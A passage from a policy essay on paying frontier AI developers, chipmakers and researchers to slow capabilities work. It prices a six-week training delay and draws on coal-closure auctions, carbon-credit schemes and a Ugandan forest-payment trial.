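The group recognised that a company could call almost anything safety research, so it would require companies to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used the safety allocation to improve its models would then pay for all the compute but share the discovery with its competitors. Publication might also make the safety work worse, since a company would be reluctant to run experiments on its best models if the results revealed how they worked. The group therefore proposed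 starting with a minimum allocation of about 5% and raising it only if the research advanced safety more than capabilities.

A broader idea, from IFP, is to encourage companies to move resources out of the riskiest research. A company could instead use existing AI to serve more customers and develop new applications, or work on making models safer and society better able to withstand them. IFP wants the plans for this reallocation to keep companies commercially viable, and does not argue that it should begin now.

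Separately, IFP would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation sign contracts with frontier developers, including ones that subsidise the compute their alignment teams use. Such a contract could become a restraint payment if it also limited capabilities research. Without that limit, a company could accept the subsidised chips, keep using all its other chips for capabilities research and advance as fast as before. IFP says that even with the full reallocation, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

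The 2025 proposal for a 25% tax credit on AI security research had the same gap. Suppose a company spent $100 million on qualifying research one year and $120 million the next. The second year's credit would be worth $5 million if it applied only to the increase, or $30 million if it applied to the full $120 million. Either way, the company could put the tax saving towards a larger training run.

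The credit's main advantage was political. Axios judged that lawmakers would accept financial incentives more easily than new rules on the industry, which Republicans had almost no interest in passing. A government might also have good reasons to buy more security research for its own sake.

### Chips that cannot train

Chipmakers could also be paid for restraint. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, describe a "hardwired pause" in which manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories would keep making chips that run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. One way to make such a chip is to build a model's weights and design permanently into it.

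Such chips already exist, but few buyers want hardware tied to a model that will soon be out of date. A pause in training would make the chips more attractive, because the approved models would stay current for longer. The professors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

They rely on government controls and an international agreement, with no payment to the chipmakers. A government could instead compensate manufacturers for the sales they gave up. Some stages of the chip supply chain have few sellers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. The government would have few contracts to negotiate, although a seller that nobody can replace can ask for a high price.

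Like an easement on land, a restriction built into a chip binds later owners. Chips that companies already own lack this restriction. The professors would phase these out as new ones became available, which would require a thorough count of the existing stock. A government could offer to buy and destroy the old chips, but it would have to find them first, and owners might sell only their oldest chips and keep training on the best.

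Training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips months or years, and the professors argue that this would be hard to hide. Smaller efforts would be much easier to hide, and would matter more as training methods improved. The approved models could also help find better methods, since chips that cannot train a model can still run one that writes code and designs experiments. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore treats limits on training and limits on running models as separate powers a government might need.

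### Researchers' time

A researcher who promises not to work on AI capabilities for a few months mainly gives up her salary and falls behind others in the field. Employers already pay for similar promises. Press reports in 2025 described non-compete agreements at Google DeepMind that kept some departing staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year while the company continued to pay them.

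These researchers gave up working for a competitor. They could do almost anything else, and DeepMind could continue its own research at full speed. The company was paying to keep its knowledge from rivals, so the agreements slowed AI only to the extent that they left skilled people idle. The agreements are also weak evidence of what researchers would charge a government, because staff accept such terms as part of a job they want. A government could not easily copy the contracts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the law there generally makes non-competes unenforceable. It could instead offer a monthly payment that stopped if the researcher returned to capabilities work. Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research after the Cold War.

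*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a similar break without paying people to take it. Each signatory would pledge to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed too. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish how many people had signed at each unnamed company, and would reveal their names only if the condition was met.

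The condition addresses the fear of going first, since nobody has to stop until enough colleagues and rivals have agreed to stop too. But it also gives each company's staff a veto. The initial list includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose researchers might face more government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job.

Money would help with some of the obstacles. Some researchers cannot afford to go months without a salary, which a payer could replace. A payment would be less help to someone who lost her job and had 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her visa. It would not persuade a researcher who thinks the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks, although she might take the money if she was already planning a sabbatical.

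An employer could respond by hiring replacements or giving more of the work to AI. One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress might depend more on compute and data than on researchers. The pledge's proposer replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not be able to have a major impact for much longer. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a company could soon lose its human researchers without slowing down much.

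### A whole company

The most sweeping option would be to buy the developer itself. A commenter on an online forum suggested that, with enough funding, someone could buy and retire most projects working towards artificial general intelligence, at least in the West. The commenter compared this with proposals to buy coal mines and leave the coal in the ground, but offered no plan or budget and identified no willing seller.

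The shareholders would sell the company and give up all its future work. Customers would also lose the existing models unless the new owner kept them running. No one would have to separate capabilities research from the company's other work, because none of it would continue. But the payer would also spend money to end much that it may not want to stop, including products people find useful and the company's safety research.

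A company that has shut down cannot break its promise, but its former staff could take their knowledge elsewhere and start again, and its shareholders would have money to invest in a new company. The commenter asked whether new organisations would immediately fill the gap, and whether researchers would accept payment to sign binding contracts not to do similar work for a set time. The commenter also asked whether the whole purchase would cost $1 trillion, and whether sympathetic donors could raise that much within five to ten years without relying on profits from AI.

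## Setting the price

Appraisers can price a farmer's development right from land sales, but nobody buys or sells the right to train a frontier model. A government would have to base the price on what the AI developer stands to lose.

### The least a seller would accept

A seller should accept any payment that leaves it no worse off than carrying on. Its reserve price is therefore

P = π + F + L − A.

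Here π is the profit the seller gives up, after all its usual costs. F is the part of those costs it must still pay. L is the lasting damage to its competitive position, such as customers who never return. A is any further cost the restraint lets it avoid, or any other gain it makes by stopping.

An invented coal plant sells €50 million of electricity a year. It spends €30 million on fuel and carbon permits and €12 million on staff and rent, so it makes €8 million. If it shuts for a year but still owes €5 million in rent, it needs €13 million to cover the rent and replace the lost profit. It can also skip a €3 million overhaul, which lowers the price to €10 million. L is zero because electricity is the same whoever makes it, so buyers will come back.

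Subtracting only the costs that stop from the lost revenue gives the same answer (50 − 30 − 7 − 3). Calculating it both ways guards against counting the rent twice. A business that barely breaks even can still be expensive to stop, because the payment must cover its continuing bills as well as its small profit.

### What the payer does not know

The seller knows these figures much better than the payer does. If one seller has a reserve price of 10 and another has a reserve price of 30, a payer that offers both of them 30 spends 60 on restraint that costs them 40. The extra 20 goes to the seller with the lower reserve price. Economists call this an information rent, the amount a seller receives above its reserve price because the payer does not know that price.

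The rent can also lead a payer to buy too little restraint. Suppose each seller's restraint is worth 40 to the payer. At a posted price of 30, both sellers accept and the payer gains 20 (80 − 60). At a posted price of 10, only the cheaper seller accepts, but the payer gains 30 (40 − 10). The payer does better by leaving out the second seller, even though that seller's restraint is worth more than it costs.

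A payer can instead negotiate with each seller and ask to see its accounts. In principle, it could then pay one seller 10 and the other 30. But the cheaper seller has an incentive to claim that its costs are also 30, and much of the reserve price depends on forecasts, which accounts cannot confirm.

In a reverse auction, sellers bid the payment they would accept, and the payer takes the lowest bids. Maryland uses an adjusted version for farmland. A seller who asks for too much risks getting nothing, and the method works only while that risk is real. If there are only two sellers and they know the payer wants both, each can ask for the most the payer will allow.

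### Germany's coal auctions

Germany used two of these methods at once. Its 2020 coal phase-out law set a closure schedule for large plants that burn lignite, or brown coal, and the government negotiated compensation with their owners. Owners of hard-coal and small lignite plants bid in tenders run by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Each owner stated how much it would accept per megawatt (MW) of capacity to stop burning coal. The law capped the bids, and each winner received the amount it bid.

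Germany's first tender for early coal plant closures, in 2020, went well for the government. It wanted to close 4,000 MW, received more offers than it needed and accepted eleven bids totalling 4,788 MW. The ceiling was €165,000 per MW, but winning bids averaged €66,259 and the lowest was €6,047, according to Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*. The total came to about €317 million, whereas paying every winner the highest successful bid, €150,000 per MW, would have cost €718 million. A posted price might have been somewhat lower than €150,000, since owners who expect to be paid what they bid usually ask for more than the least they would accept.

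The second tender was also oversubscribed, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) put the highest winning bid well below the ceiling. After that, bidders became scarce:

| Tender | Sought (MW) | Accepted (MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) | Average (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 4,788 | 6,047 to 150,000 | 66,259 |
| Third | 2,481 | 2,133 | 0 to 155,000 | 102,799 |
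| Fifth | 1,223 | 1,016 | 0 to 107,000 | 45,000 |
| Seventh | 542 | about 280 | 45,000 to 85,000 | not given |

Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) noted that every bidder in the third tender won, including, for the first time, those who had asked for the most. The government paid about €219 million, more than two-thirds of what it spent in the first round, for less than half as much capacity. An owner who expects too few bidders has no reason to ask for less than the legal ceiling, and the highest bids in the third and fifth tenders were exactly at the ceilings for those rounds.

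Some owners bid zero, presumably because they were going to close or switch fuel anyway, and the government lost nothing by accepting their bids. Others in the same position may have bid €100,000 and received it.

Two features of the law kept the bill from rising further. The ceiling fell over time, so an owner who waited for a later round risked being paid less. The government could also close plants without paying. In the last tender, in 2023, owners offered about 262 MW less than the government wanted. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), the regulator would make up the difference by banning coal at the oldest plant on its list, HLB7, a unit of nearly 780 MW, with 30 months' notice and no compensation. Even at the lowest winning price in that round, a plant of that size would have earned its owner about €35 million. The seven rounds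 closed or converted more than 40 plants, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW.

### Negotiating with the lignite owners

An auction would have been of little use for the large lignite plants, because two companies, RWE and LEAG, owned most of them. The government agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. These sums are not directly comparable with the hard-coal bids, because the lignite companies also own the mines beside their plants and must pay to restore the land.

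The European Commission has to approve large government payments to companies. It approved the hard-coal tenders in November 2020, before the first results were out, but in March 2021 it opened an in-depth investigation into the lignite deals. It doubted that Germany should compensate the owners for profits they might have made far in the future. It also questioned the fuel and carbon prices in Germany's forecasts. A higher carbon price makes lignite less profitable, so raising the carbon price in a forecast may reduce a plant's estimated value to almost nothing.

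The Commission cleared RWE's payment in December 2023. In 2024, Germany proposed a different design for LEAG. About €1.2 billion would cover restoring the mines and supporting workers, while up to €550 million for lost profits would depend on whether the plants would have been profitable. This reduced the need to agree on a forecast in advance, but someone must still estimate what a closed plant would have earned.

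Frontier AI would be closer to the lignite case than the hard-coal one, because it also has few sellers and their reserve prices would depend heavily on forecasts.

### Pricing a six-week delay

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 produced enough figures to try the formula on a frontier developer. Suppose a government asks the company to start one large training run six weeks late but leaves it free to do everything else. The calculation below uses the later figures in the prospectus because the 2025 accounts are already out of date. Those accounts show revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and the company took in almost four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Assumptions are introduced by the word "assume". They are illustrative and do not come from the company.

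The first step is to estimate the lost revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, up from $71 billion a month earlier (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Share Price*, 2026). If it would have kept growing by $10 billion a month, a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) that stopped all growth would leave annualised revenue $14 billion lower. If new models account for only half of the growth, the gap is $7 billion. If that gap lasts a year before the company closes it, the company loses $7 billion in revenue.

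The next step is to estimate the profit on those sales. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, a loss of about 3 cents per dollar of sales, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). (Its net loss was much larger, but that mostly reflects changes in the value of notes that convert into shares.) If the lost sales would have been no more profitable than the rest, the profit forgone is about −$0.2 billion. On that basis alone, the company would not need to be paid.

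But most of its costs would continue. In the first half of 2026, serving customers, partner fees and marketing took about 34 cents of each dollar of revenue, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If these are the only costs that stop when a sale is lost, the costs that continue come to about 69 cents per dollar of revenue, or $4.8 billion on $7 billion of sales.

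Compute is a large part of the costs that continue. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion on long-term purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due by the end of 2030 (Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026)). Not all of this is fixed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, but warns that the totals were not calculated on the same basis.

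The delay would also free some chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If two-thirds of that went to research, training and internal use, as in the first half of the year, those uses cost about $3 billion every six weeks. This estimate assumes that the delayed run would have needed a third of that, or $1 billion of compute, and that the company would use those chips to serve customers instead. It could probably find buyers, because the prospectus describes demand as greater than the available compute. If the chips earned $2.08 per dollar of cost, the company's second-quarter average, Anthropic would keep about $1.7 billion after partner fees and marketing.

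The remaining cost is the company's lost competitive position. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, including stock options and similar securities. I assume that the delay permanently costs it 1% of that value, on top of the first year's losses.

| Part of the price | Amount | What it mainly depends on |
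|---|---|---|
| Profit forgone (π) | −$0.2 billion | How much growth comes from new models, and how soon the gap closes |
| Costs that continue (F) | $4.8 billion | Which costs stop when sales are lost |
| Lost competitive position (L) | $15 billion | A guess of 1% of the company's value |
| Income from freed chips (A) | −$1.7 billion | The size of the run and the demand for the chips |
| Reserve price (P) | $17.9 billion | |

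The lost competitive position is the largest part of the price and the hardest to know. If the loss is 0.1% of the company's value, the reserve price is about $4 billion. If it is 4%, the reserve price is about $63 billion. The higher figure has some basis. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reports that prediction markets marked the company down by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue, after a period when its models had been weaker relative to its rivals'. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. No auditor could determine the loss, because it depends on what other companies release during the delay, and the seller would argue for a high number.

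Anthropic delayed its November run without being paid, which is evidence that the true figure can be much lower. Its reserve price for that run was apparently zero or less, because the delay also made time for security and alignment work. That benefit belongs in A, but the calculation leaves it out. A government that had offered $17.9 billion in October would have paid for a delay that was about to happen anyway.

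The price would probably rise if the government waited. Half of $900.9 billion, spread over the years to 2030, averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. The company would have more chips to pay for in any period when its revenue fell behind.

### Why three can be cheaper than one

Of that $17.9 billion, $15 billion compensates the developer for falling behind its rivals. If the rivals stop for the same six weeks, customers have no better model to switch to, and the $15 billion largely disappears, leaving a payment of about $2.9 billion. Restraining three identical developers would then cost $8.7 billion in total, about half the price of restraining one alone.

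More generally, let m be what a developer loses whatever its rivals do, and L what it loses only because they carry on. Restraining one developer costs m + L and restraining all N costs N × m, so restraining the whole group is cheaper when (N − 1) × m is less than L. With the figures above, that holds for up to six identical companies. Real developers are not identical, and if they all moved chips to serving customers at once, prices might fall and each would earn less from those chips. A rival outside the agreement, perhaps in China, would also bring back some of the $15 billion loss.

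*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to think that L is the main term. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers approaching very advanced AI. Each gains by arriving before the others but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. He supposes that each puts half of its compute into capabilities research and calculates what would make that worthwhile. At that speed, one more month of delay would reduce the accumulated danger by 8.3%, by his measure. A developer's impatience and its disregard for the danger it imposes on others would justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.75% a month. The race to be first must account for the rest, about nine-tenths of the total.

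That share follows from how strong Gan made the contest in his model. He chose the strength so that the developers would race at the speed he had assumed, rather than measuring it from their behaviour. The model also contains no payments. But it suggests that paying a single developer to hold back would be poor value as well as expensive, because its rivals would slow down only partly in response.

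To get the lower price, the payer has to write the contracts so that none takes effect until all three developers have signed. Refusing would then only return all three to the race, so a payment of m is enough. If two developers were already bound, the third could refuse, keep training and win their customers, so it would want at least m plus the value of those customers. Whether competition law would allow such linked contracts is a separate question.

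Linking the contracts also gives every developer a veto, which it can use to hold out for more money. A reverse auction would not help, because it relies on rejecting the highest bids, and the government needs every developer to sign. Germany faced the same problem in its later tenders and dealt with it by keeping the option of a ban. A government without the power to stop training, or the will to use it, could not respond that way to a developer that asked for $50 billion.

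### The most a payer should offer

A payer also needs to know the most it should pay for restraint. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much a society should be willing to spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He begins with the value that American government agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, a person should pay up to $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% chance of dying.

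His model has one decision. People divide their income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

The first term is the satisfaction they get from consuming now. The second is the value V of the rest of their lives, discounted by β because it lies in the future, and multiplied by the chance that they survive. More spending lowers the risk δ but leaves less to consume. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

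s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income.

In a fuller calculation, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and that it arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, a country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

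Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9% of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The average was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the right amount was zero. Spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. For example, if the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1% and the other assumptions stayed the same, the right amount would be zero.

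Even the average, nearly $7,000 per American per year, is far more than the cost of a short delay, since $17.9 billion is a one-time cost of about $53 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, it is worth paying $53 per person to reduce everyone's chance of dying by about one in 190,000. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future.

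Jones's figures suggest that the budget need not be the obstacle, but they do not show that a six-week delay is worth $17.9 billion. He assumes that money reduces the risk at a certain rate, but nobody knows whether a delay would reduce it at all. If a single developer stopped and a less careful one took the lead, the risk might go up. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed, so his model leaves out what people lose when its benefits arrive late. In earlier work he found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality from other causes. A government should worry much less about the budget than about paying for a delay that achieves nothing.

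### What customers would lose

A restraint payment mostly moves money from taxpayers to shareholders. Society as a whole loses what people go without, including the services that better or more plentiful AI would have given them. Gan (2026) tries to measure this loss in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. His hypothetical developer uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. With this split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything.

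Halving the research share delays the end of this period by only about four months. In the model, research speed depends on the square root of the compute used, so half the compute gives about 71% of the speed. The developer's compute also doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every twelve. At full speed the research accumulated after 18 months is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. The slower developer reaches the same total when

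2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √2,

which gives t = 22.1 months. Without the growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

Such a delay means customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research would have freed up once it finished. The developer could instead leave research alone and take chips for safety work from those serving customers, which would also harm them. Gan asks which option harms customers less for each unit of danger removed. On his main assumptions, it is slowing research, provided research uses more than about 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that slowing research would harm customers less, although the 73% also includes serving free users and the company's own use of its models.

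A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), estimates what customers would give up if a regulator promised both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year. In the policies it examines, the developer spends several months on safety research alone and then resumes development. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the policy with the smallest loss to customers deprives them of 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If it is only just productive enough for both promises to hold, a similar policy deprives them of 13%.

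Gan takes his estimate of the danger at full speed, a 75% chance of losing control of AI, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also tests 25% in the paper on allocating compute. His results show what would follow if either figure were right, but they aren't evidence for either one. The percentages in his results can't be added to a bill in dollars, because they refer to an index of how much customers value the services, and the model has no prices to convert that index into money.

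## Paying for restraint that would have happened anyway

A payer can negotiate a low price and still waste its money if the seller would have held back anyway. Such sellers are hard to avoid because they ask for the least. An auction takes the lowest bids, and an owner with nothing to give up can bid as low as anyone, as the zero bids in Germany's coal tenders suggest.

Many schemes offer a fixed rate instead of holding an auction. The payment is then

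T = r × (b − x),

where r is the rate, b is the baseline and x is what the seller actually does. Let x₀ be what the seller would have done without the scheme. The quantity the payer pays for then has two parts:

b − x = (b − x₀) + (x₀ − x).

The payment caused only the restraint x₀ − x. The payer pays the same rate for the other part, b − x₀, which is how much the payer overestimated the seller's plans.

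Suppose three factories plan to emit 60, 100 and 140 tonnes of a pollutant next year, and each can cut emissions for €12 a tonne. The payer knows only the average, so it gives every factory a baseline of 100 and offers €10 for each tonne below it. The factories that planned 100 and 140 decline, since cutting would cost more than it earned. The factory that planned 60 signs up, changes nothing and collects €400. The baseline was right on average, but the errors don't cancel out because only the factory whose baseline was too high takes part, a problem economists call adverse selection.

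A higher rate only partly helps. At €13 a tonne, the factory that planned to emit 100 tonnes would join and cut its emissions to zero. The factory that planned to emit 60 would also cut its emissions, but it would still receive €520 for the 40 tonnes it had not planned to emit.

### Bribes and charges

If the baseline is fixed, a payment and a tax at the same rate lead a company to the same choice, as in the earlier example of a tax on compute. In *Asymmetry Between Bribes and Charges* (1966), Morton Kamien, Nancy Schwartz and Trenery Dolbear showed that this equivalence fails when a polluter can influence its own baseline. Each unit added to the baseline b raises the payment by the rate r, even if the seller then behaves no differently.

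A factory that earns 20x − x² a year from emitting x units will, if left alone, emit 10 units and earn 100. Suppose the government announces that next year it will pay the factory 4 for each unit it emits below this year's level. The factory will then give up every unit worth less than 4 to it and emit 8, just as it would under a tax of 4 per unit.

But each extra unit the factory emits this year raises its baseline and adds 4 to next year's payment, so it emits 12 units this year. Its profit this year drops from 100 to 96, while next year's payment rises from 8 to 16. Over the two years it emits 20 units, the same as without the scheme. A tax of 4 starting next year would have cut the total to 18.

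A longer scheme makes the incentive stronger. If the payments lasted three years, the factory would emit 16 units in the baseline year and 8 in each of the next three, for a total of 40. It would also have emitted 40 over those four years without the scheme. The totals are exactly equal only because the example uses a particular profit formula and ignores interest, but a seller whose baseline depends on its own recent behaviour always has some reason to inflate it.

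Payments and taxes also have opposite effects on the number of companies. Suppose a new factory could earn the same 20x − x² but had fixed costs of 102 a year. Nobody would build it without the scheme, because the most it could earn is 100. If the government gives it a baseline of 10, it earns 96 from emitting 8 units and receives a payment of 8, for a profit of 2. The government has paid for 2 units of restraint and caused 8 units of new pollution. A tax would have made the factory even less attractive to build.

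Taxes are not better in every model, though. *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges* (Plott and Mestelman, 1968) describes a model in which companies lack complete information and adjust over time. In that model the bribe, but not the tax, gives the best outcome. Plott and Mestelman concluded that the ranking depends on the details of each model. Evidence from real schemes is therefore more useful here than another model.

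### Factories that made more waste gas

The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gases and sell those credits to polluters in richer countries. About a third of the credits went to factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Making it also produces HFC-23, a byproduct that is a very powerful greenhouse gas.

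A factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed. According to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016), the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and only about $35,000 a year to run. In 2005 the Öko-Institut, a German research organisation, warned that the credits could be worth more than it cost to make the refrigerant, so companies might build new factories just to earn them.

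For most projects, regulators calculated the baseline by taking a factory's highest annual output of refrigerant in the early 2000s and multiplying it by its lowest recorded ratio of waste gas to refrigerant, or by 3% if that was lower. The scheme became public in 2003, but the regulators counted output through 2004. A factory that made an extra 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant in its best year could, at a ratio of 3%, add 30 tonnes of HFC-23 to its baseline and earn up to 351,000 more credits a year for at least seven years. Munnings and colleagues cite earlier research that found factories did increase their waste gas during the baseline years.

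The factories also adjusted production in response to the rules after the baseline years. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. One factory sharply cut or stopped production once it could earn no more credits that year, which suggests that it had been making refrigerant partly to earn credits for destroying the waste HFC-23.

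Even so, the scheme may not have increased emissions overall. Munnings and colleagues compared the baselines of 12 factories, 11 of them in China, with three projections of what the factories would have emitted without credits. Some credits rewarded reductions that never happened, but because baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew, some real reductions earned no credits.

| Projected emissions without the scheme | Credited reductions that never happened (tonnes of HFC-23) | Real reductions that earned no credits (tonnes of HFC-23) | Net effect on emissions (tonnes of HFC-23) |
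|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues consider a net effect near zero the most likely. Their figure of −15 tonnes is less certain than it looks, because the intermediate projection rests on a growth rate that one industry expert suggested. The low projection is hard to believe, because it assumes that factories would have started installing the equipment in 2005 without being paid, and Munnings and colleagues know of no factory in a developing country that did. But the high projection relies on rapid growth in refrigerant production, and if Schneider is right, the credits caused some of that production.

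The factories accepted baselines below their true emissions because destroying the gas was so cheap. A seller will forgo payment for some of its restraint if it earns enough on the rest. Munnings and colleagues warn that projects with ordinary costs would probably drop out if given such baselines.

A related scheme in Russia had weaker rules. Host governments could choose whether to ask for international supervision, and only 3% of the credits came from projects that had it. Before one Russian chemical plant could earn credits, it produced about 2 tonnes of waste sulphur hexafluoride, another greenhouse gas, for every 100 tonnes it made to sell. From 2008 to 2010, it produced 16.9 tonnes for every 100. Schneider estimated that two Russian plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*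 (2015). A later review, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, estimates that 68% of HFC-23 credits represented real reductions, compared with 16% for sulphur hexafluoride.

### Forests in less danger than they seemed

Forest credits show that a baseline can be far too high even if nobody cheats. In REDD+ projects, a developer predicts how much forest an area would lose without protection and sells credits for the difference between that baseline and the actual loss. Each credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide.

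West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, tested such forecasts in six countries. For each project they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected areas that had been losing forest at a similar rate before the project began. They estimated the project's effect as the difference in forest loss between the site and its control after the project began. Only 6 of the 26 sites showed evidence of losing less forest than their controls. Across the 18 projects with enough public data, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. Replacing the forecasts with the loss in the control areas reduced this to 5.5 million credits, or 6.2% of the forecast total.

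Some developers may have exaggerated to sell more credits, while others may have extrapolated honestly from a period of unusually rapid clearing. The rules also tended to fix a baseline for ten years, even if pressure on the forest eased.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) argued in a rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, that many of the control areas were unsuitable. For one project in Congolese rainforest, three of the four controls were in savanna woodland. The project existed to stop a logging concession from becoming active, yet none of its controls lay in a logging concession. The critics also objected that the satellite data missed much of the real clearing, which could hide a project's success. One of them sat on an advisory group for Verra, the organisation that certified the credits, but the Congolese controls were a poor match regardless.

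Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors in the work of West and colleagues. One was comparing their estimates with the number of credits developers forecast rather than the smaller number they received. Correcting both errors would raise the share of real credits from about 6% to 9.8%, which is still very low.

More recent work also found that projects received far too many credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. The projects had received almost eleven times as many credits as they should have, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* (2026), although four in five had protected some forest. The 2025 preprint of *Learning lessons from over-crediting* reports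 that the choice of forest map did not explain the excess, which weakens the objection about satellite data. The review that covered the refrigerant factories gives a higher estimate of the share of forest credits that were real, at 25%.

The price of real restraint is the rate paid divided by the share of restraint that would not have happened anyway. If a credit for one tonne of emissions costs $10 and 10% of credits are real, the buyer pays $100 for each tonne it prevents. If 25% are real, it pays $40. Either price might still be worth paying, but a buyer who believes the price is $10 will buy the wrong amount, and may also emit more itself because it relies on credits that represent no reduction.

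### A trial in Uganda

The best evidence that payments can work comes from an experiment that did not depend on a forecast. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) studied 121 villages in western Uganda, which had 1,099 landowners according to J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services*. In 60 villages chosen at random, forest owners could receive 70,000 Ugandan shillings a year (a little under $30 at the time) for each hectare of forest they conserved over two years.

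Tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages offered payments and by 9.1% in the others, so the offer cut the loss by more than half. The villages that received the offer were chosen at random, so the others give a good estimate of what would have happened without the money. There was also no evidence that owners cut trees on nearby land instead.

Most of the money still paid for trees that would have survived anyway. Of every 100 hectares of tree cover, about 96 remained in the villages with payments, and about 91 would have remained without them. If every owner had enrolled, the scheme would have paid for nearly 20 hectares for each one it saved. At 140,000 shillings a hectare over two years, each hectare saved would have cost about 2.7 million shillings, or roughly $1,100. The figure would be lower if some owners turned the offer down. A scheme can pay mostly for restraint that would have happened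 anyway and still be good value, as long as the rate is low and the payer knows how much difference the payments made.

### When sellers expect to be paid

The Ugandan owners had little time to prepare for the offer, but fishers often have more. Governments sometimes buy and retire fishing boats when a fleet has grown too large for its fish stocks, and a boat owner who has seen one buyback may expect another.

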